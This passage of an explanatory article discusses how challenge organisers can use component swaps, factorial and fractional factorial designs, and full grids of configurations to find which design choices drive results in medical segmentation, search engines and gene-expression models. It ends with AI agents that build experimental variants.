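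Chen and colleagues published how many attempts each team made in LUMIR, but not what the teams changed between attempts. These counts show how hard each team tried, but an analysis of design choices would need at least a line from the team about each change.

### Code and descriptions in a common format

LUMIR documented the final systems better. Chen and colleagues published a table of 21 methods that marks which of 18 design features each one had, such as separate encoders for the two scans or an attention mechanism. Eleven methods were submissions, and ten were established methods that the organisers ran for comparison. The table is close to the common format that the BIAS guideline recommended only as a future possibility.

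A regression on such a table is possible but not reliable, because with 18 features and 21 methods it could fit almost any set of scores. All 11 submissions also used cross-correlation to measure how similar two scans were, so their results can't show whether that was a good choice.

Teams also had to submit their systems as containers, packages that run on the organisers' computers. This let the organisers test every system after the challenge on scans it had not been designed for, including scans of macaques, children with ADHD and patients with Alzheimer's disease. Testing the same systems on more kinds of cases can show where a design fails. For example, the system that was best at aligning ordinary scans of different people fell to seventh on another type of scan.

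A container normally holds only the finished network, so organisers can run it but need the training code to retrain it without, for example, data augmentation. Marot and colleagues point out that training code is much harder to check than code that only runs the system, because the final model often results from many rounds of training. They also recommend asking for readable, commented code and a short document, even when the platform already has a working copy.

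They suggest describing submissions through a mix of multiple-choice questions, which are easier to analyse, and free text. Missing answers can reduce the number of submissions available for analysis. *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* left models with incomplete descriptions out of its main comparison of training and test performance. That still left 18,060 models, but a challenge with 12 submissions would lose a quarter of them if three were incomplete.

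### Swapping one component at a time

Organisers who have working code can change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. AssetOpsBench partly did this by letting teams change only one part of the agent in each track. In an ablation or component swap, the organisers make the change themselves, so differences between teams don't affect the comparison.

LUMIR happens to include such a swap. Two of the ten established methods were the same network, uniGradICON, with and without instance optimisation, an extra step that keeps adjusting the result for each pair of scans. In aligning ordinary scans of different healthy adults, the step raised the mean Dice from 0.750 to 0.763. A comparison between teams suggests the opposite. On the same scans, the three submissions that used instance optimisation averaged 0.761 and the eight that didn't averaged 0.771.

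The swap is better evidence about what the step does, at least for that network, since the three submissions may have scored lower because of their other features. The swap also showed that the gain required more computing time, which rose from 17 seconds to 21 minutes per pair of scans on an ordinary processor.

Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran the largest recent set of controlled comparisons in medical segmentation, reported in *nnU-Net Revisited*. They trained 19 configurations of published methods on six data sets. For each data set, they split the cases into five parts and trained each configuration five times, each time testing on a different part (five-fold cross-validation). Every configuration had to fit on the same type of graphics processor.

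One of their tests concerned U-Mamba, which adds Mamba layers to a U-Net, the standard segmentation network. Mamba layers are a recent technique for relating distant parts of an image. U-Mamba's developers had reported better results than the original nnU-Net. But U-Mamba also had residual connections, which let information bypass some layers, and the original nnU-Net had none. Isensee and colleagues therefore ran U-Mamba with its Mamba layers switched off. The table gives the mean Dice as a percentage.

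| Data set | Original nnU-Net | U-Mamba without Mamba layers | U-Mamba with Mamba layers at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 83.08 | 83.69 | 83.51 |
| ACDC (heart) | 91.54 | 91.89 | 91.79 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 80.09 | 80.57 | 80.40 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 91.24 | 91.26 | 91.26 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 86.04 | 85.98 | 86.22 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 88.64 | 89.04 | 89.13 |
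| Average | 86.77 | 87.07 | 87.05 |

U-Mamba beat the original nnU-Net by 0.28 points on average, but it did just as well without its Mamba layers. A second version, with Mamba layers throughout the first half of the network, did about half a point worse than the version without any. Isensee and colleagues conclude that the Mamba layers had no effect and that the reported gains come from the residual U-Net.

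A swap can also show whether pre-training helps, which the KiTS21 ranking left open. Isensee and colleagues trained one large network, STU-Net, both from scratch and after pre-training on another collection of scans. The effect of pre-training depended on the task. It raised the network's Dice score by 2.5 points on kidney tumours and 1.3 on liver tumours, but by only 0.1 on the abdominal organs in AMOS. On brain tumours, training the pre-trained network failed at the default settings.

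### What swaps cost and where they mislead

Training each of the 19 configurations once took between 8 and 233 hours on one graphics processor, or 697 hours in total. If every data set took about as long, training all 19 configurations 30 times (five times for each of six data sets) would take roughly 21,000 processor hours, or more than two years on a single processor. Comparing U-Mamba with and without Mamba layers at its centre would take only about 1,440 of these hours. Organisers with a modest budget can therefore test one or two important claims, but not every method in the table.

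The data should be chosen so that differences between methods are large enough to see. Isensee and colleagues divided the standard deviation between methods by the typical standard deviation of one method's scores across five parts of the data. The ratio was 4.7 for AMOS and 4.4 for KiTS but only 0.9 for BTCV, which they consider a poor choice for comparing methods. Without three weak configurations from one toolkit, the KiTS ratio falls to 1.6. The ratio also slightly understates how well each data set separates methods, because some of the variation between parts comes from hard cases that lower all the methods' scores together.

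A swap may be unfair to a method if the rest of the system doesn't suit it. On the heart scans, a convolutional network called MedNeXt scored 92.65 against 91.69 for a large nnU-Net, but MedNeXt used a finer resolution between slices. When Isensee and colleagues gave the nnU-Net a similar resolution, it scored 92.64. On BTCV, the same change closed about half of the gap. Someone comparing only the original scores would have attributed the gain to the architecture, when it came largely from how the images were prepared.

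Tuning causes a similar problem. Default settings are a fair test of what a new user would get, but not of what a system can do. Auto3DSeg, another segmentation toolkit, had won the 2023 kidney tumour challenge, but with default settings its best network scored 81.1 on kidney tumours, compared with 86.0 for the original nnU-Net. On one of the five parts, Isensee and colleagues raised that network's score from 83.7 to 87.8 by following an official tutorial and using six times as much processor time. A medium-sized nnU-Net scored 87.9 on that part after 11 hours of training, while the tuned system needed about 247 hours.

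The researchers also developed nnU-Net, and people usually know best how to tune their own system, so poor tuning of the rivals may have contributed to the result. A test that Bassi and colleagues published later in 2024 makes this explanation less likely. The inventors trained their own algorithms, and convolutional networks built with nnU-Net again did well. In 2026, Kutlu and colleagues found that three very different networks failed on the same liver tumours, which also suggests that architecture matters less than developers of new architectures tend to claim. However, neither study isolated individual components as the Mamba test did.

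### Eight systems for three choices

Changing one component at a time is a wasteful way to study several. A factorial experiment tests them in combination, and every system then contributes to the estimate of every effect. With three choices that are each either on or off, there are eight possible systems. These are hypothetical Dice scores:

| System | Pre-training | Ensembling | Extra augmentation | Dice |
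|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | 0.70 |
| 2 | on | off | off | 0.76 |
| 3 | off | on | off | 0.72 |
| 4 | on | on | off | 0.78 |
| 5 | off | off | on | 0.74 |
| 6 | on | off | on | 0.76 |
| 7 | off | on | on | 0.76 |
| 8 | on | on | on | 0.78 |

The four systems with pre-training average 0.77 and the four without it average 0.73, so pre-training adds 0.04. Each group contains two systems with ensembling and two with extra augmentation, so neither can distort the comparison. Dividing the same eight systems by ensembling or by extra augmentation shows that each adds 0.02.

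An organiser who changed one thing at a time would need 16 systems to compare four with four for each choice: four copies of the basic version and four of each altered one. The factorial experiment also shows whether the choices affect each other, which those 16 systems would not. Pre-training adds 0.06 without extra augmentation but only 0.02 with it, perhaps because both make up for a shortage of training scans. Someone who tested each choice only on the basic system would find gains of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04 and expect 0.82 from all three together, but the actual score is 0.78.

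### Seven choices in eight systems

Every further choice doubles the number of systems, so seven choices require 128. The British statistician David Finney introduced a cheaper alternative in 1945, the fractional factorial design, which tests only a carefully chosen part of the combinations. This one covers seven choices, A to G, with eight systems:

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
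| 1 | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | off | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on | off | off | off |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on | off | off |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 8 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |

The first three columns contain all eight combinations of A, B and C. D is on whenever A and B have the same setting, and similar rules fix E, F and G. Each choice is on in four systems and off in four, and within each group of four, each of the other choices is on exactly twice. An organiser can therefore estimate each of the seven effects by comparing the four systems that have the choice on with the four that have it off, as before.

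However, the design can't separate the effect of D from an interaction between A and B. Suppose D is useless, but A and B together add 0.04 beyond their separate effects. Only systems 4 and 8 have both A and B, and both also have D. The average score of the four systems with D therefore rises by 0.02, and D appears to help. The seven choices form 21 pairs, and the effect of each choice is mixed up in this way with the interactions of three pairs.

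Eight systems are enough to find the choices worth studying further if interactions are negligible. If interactions might matter, the organiser can build eight more systems with every setting reversed. In the example, A and B would then be on together twice with D and twice without it, so the false effect of D would disappear. Sixteen systems are still far fewer than 128, though the interactions between different pairs of choices still can't be fully separated from each other.

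### Search engines in every combination

Whether interactions are negligible depends on the field, and search-engine researchers have answered the question unusually completely for theirs. In *A General Linear Mixed Models Approach to Study System Component Effects*, Ferro and Silvello (2016) explain why they did not simply analyse entries to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The entries aren't a systematic sample of the possible combinations of components, and their descriptions often don't specify the exact components used.

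They built the combinations themselves, an approach they call a grid of points. A larger study, *Towards an Anatomy of IR System Component Performances* (2017), combined three parts of a search engine: a stop list, which removes common words such as "the"; a stemmer, which reduces related words to one form; and a retrieval model, the formula that scores each document. There were six options for the stop list and six for the stemmer, each including "none", and 17 retrieval models, which gave 612 search engines. A second grid, which replaced stemmers with short sequences of letters, had 816.

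Ferro and Silvello ran every engine on 100 search requests, or topics, over about 528,000 news documents. They analysed the scores with a mixed model:

$$y_{ijkl} = \mu + t_i + a_j + b_k + c_l + (ab)_{jk} + (ac)_{jl} + (bc)_{kl} + (abc)_{jkl} + \varepsilon_{ijkl}$$

The term μ is the overall average, and t is a random effect for the topic, since some requests are hard for every engine. The terms a, b and c are the effects of the stop list, stemmer and retrieval model. The terms in brackets are interactions, and ε is whatever remains.

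The measure of effect size is roughly the share of the variation that a term explains once the other terms are accounted for. It was 0.068 for stop lists, 0.047 for retrieval models and 0.027 for stemmers. The interaction between stop lists and retrieval models was 0.117, larger than the effect of any single component.

This interaction could change which engine was better. With one of the stop lists and a stemmer, BM25, a widely used retrieval model, had an average precision of 0.238, while another model, DirichletLM, had 0.197. With neither a stop list nor a stemmer, BM25 had 0.158 and DirichletLM 0.191. A developer who compared the models only under the second condition would choose DirichletLM and miss the better combination. A fractional design that assumed no interactions could have been badly misleading.

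The same interaction was also the largest effect in web search, at 0.092, so it wasn't specific to news. The other interactions in the grid with stemmers were not significant, but Ferro and Silvello note that their experiment lacked the statistical power to detect one between stemmers and retrieval models. They also kept each retrieval model at its default settings, so some of the differences might shrink with tuning.

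Their method was practical because these search engines need no training. By contrast, training 612 segmentation systems once each would take about 5,500 processor hours, even at the nine hours per system that the original nnU-Net needed.

### Thirty thousand models of gene activity

The MAQC-II study had far more models than any of these, but most of them did not come from a designed experiment. The 36 teams chose their own methods, which included 17 ways of preparing the data, nine ways of removing differences between laboratory batches, 33 ways of selecting genes, 24 classification algorithms and six ways of checking a model on the training data. The teams' models covered only a small part of the more than 700,000 possible combinations, and each team favoured its own methods, so the study could not fully separate the effect of a team's skill from the effect of its methods.

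The organisers added safeguards that other challenges could copy. They included four control outcomes without telling the teams what they meant. Two were the patients' sex and two were random labels. Any apparent success in predicting the random labels must be luck, so these labels show how well a method can score by chance. The organisers also had teams repeat the work with the training and test data swapped, which helps to show whether a result depends on which patients were used for training.

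Within the same project, Popovici, Chen and colleagues (2010) ran a full factorial experiment, reported in *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty*. They combined five ways of selecting genes with eight classification algorithms and applied all 40 combinations to three prediction problems in breast cancer. The easy problem was predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. The two harder ones were predicting whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumour, among all patients and among those whose tumours lack these receptors. The researchers trained the models on 130 patients and tested them on another 100.

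The choice of method had only a modest effect. The difficulty of the problem and the number of patients available for training mattered more. One group built all 120 models to a common plan, so differences in skill between teams can't explain this result. It agrees with the consortium's finding across its 36 teams, and the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Small differences between methods may have gone undetected, because chemotherapy eliminated the tumour in only 15 of the 100 test patients.

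### Can AI agents build the variants?

The experiments described so far required researchers to program or adapt every system. AI agents can now do much of that work. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them to enter a challenge on predicting how switching off a gene affects human cells. In 34 days, the agents ran 4,550 experiments and made 47 official submissions. A researcher steered them with a few short messages a day.

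The campaign cost about $7,703, or $1.69 per experiment, with $4,040 spent on processor time and $3,663 on language models. The official validation score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, and the final entry ranked 102nd of 807 teams on the test data, so the agents were working on a reasonably competitive system.

These 4,550 experiments are still poorly suited to an analysis of factors, because the agents kept whatever seemed to work and built on it, much as a human team does between attempts. The largest gain, 0.045, came from combining three components they had developed separately, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a campaign can't be repeated as a controlled study of its many causes.

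The agents' own scoring was also unreliable at first. They could make only two official submissions a day, so they judged most experiments with a local substitute for the official score. The first version correlated with the official score at only 0.24, and later versions reached about 0.8. One change raised the official score by 0.012 but lowered the local one by 0.010, so an ablation based on the local score would have made a helpful component look harmful.

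Challenge organisers can score as many variants as they like because they hold the hidden test data. They could give an agent the winning code and a fixed list of eight versions to build. If the list is complete before the first score arrives, the agent can't drift towards whatever scores well. The organisers would still need to check that each version works as intended, since a bug would look like a bad design choice, and that the agent spends equal effort on tuning each one.

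Such experiments are already affordable for small systems. Training eight versions of the original nnU-Net on one data set, with five-fold cross-validation, would take about 360 processor hours, or $720 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Training all 128 combinations of seven choices would cost about $11,500. With the slowest network in *nnU-Net Revisited*, even eight versions would cost more than $18,000. Agents reduce only the cost of programming, so organisers will still have to limit experiments on large networks to a few questions.
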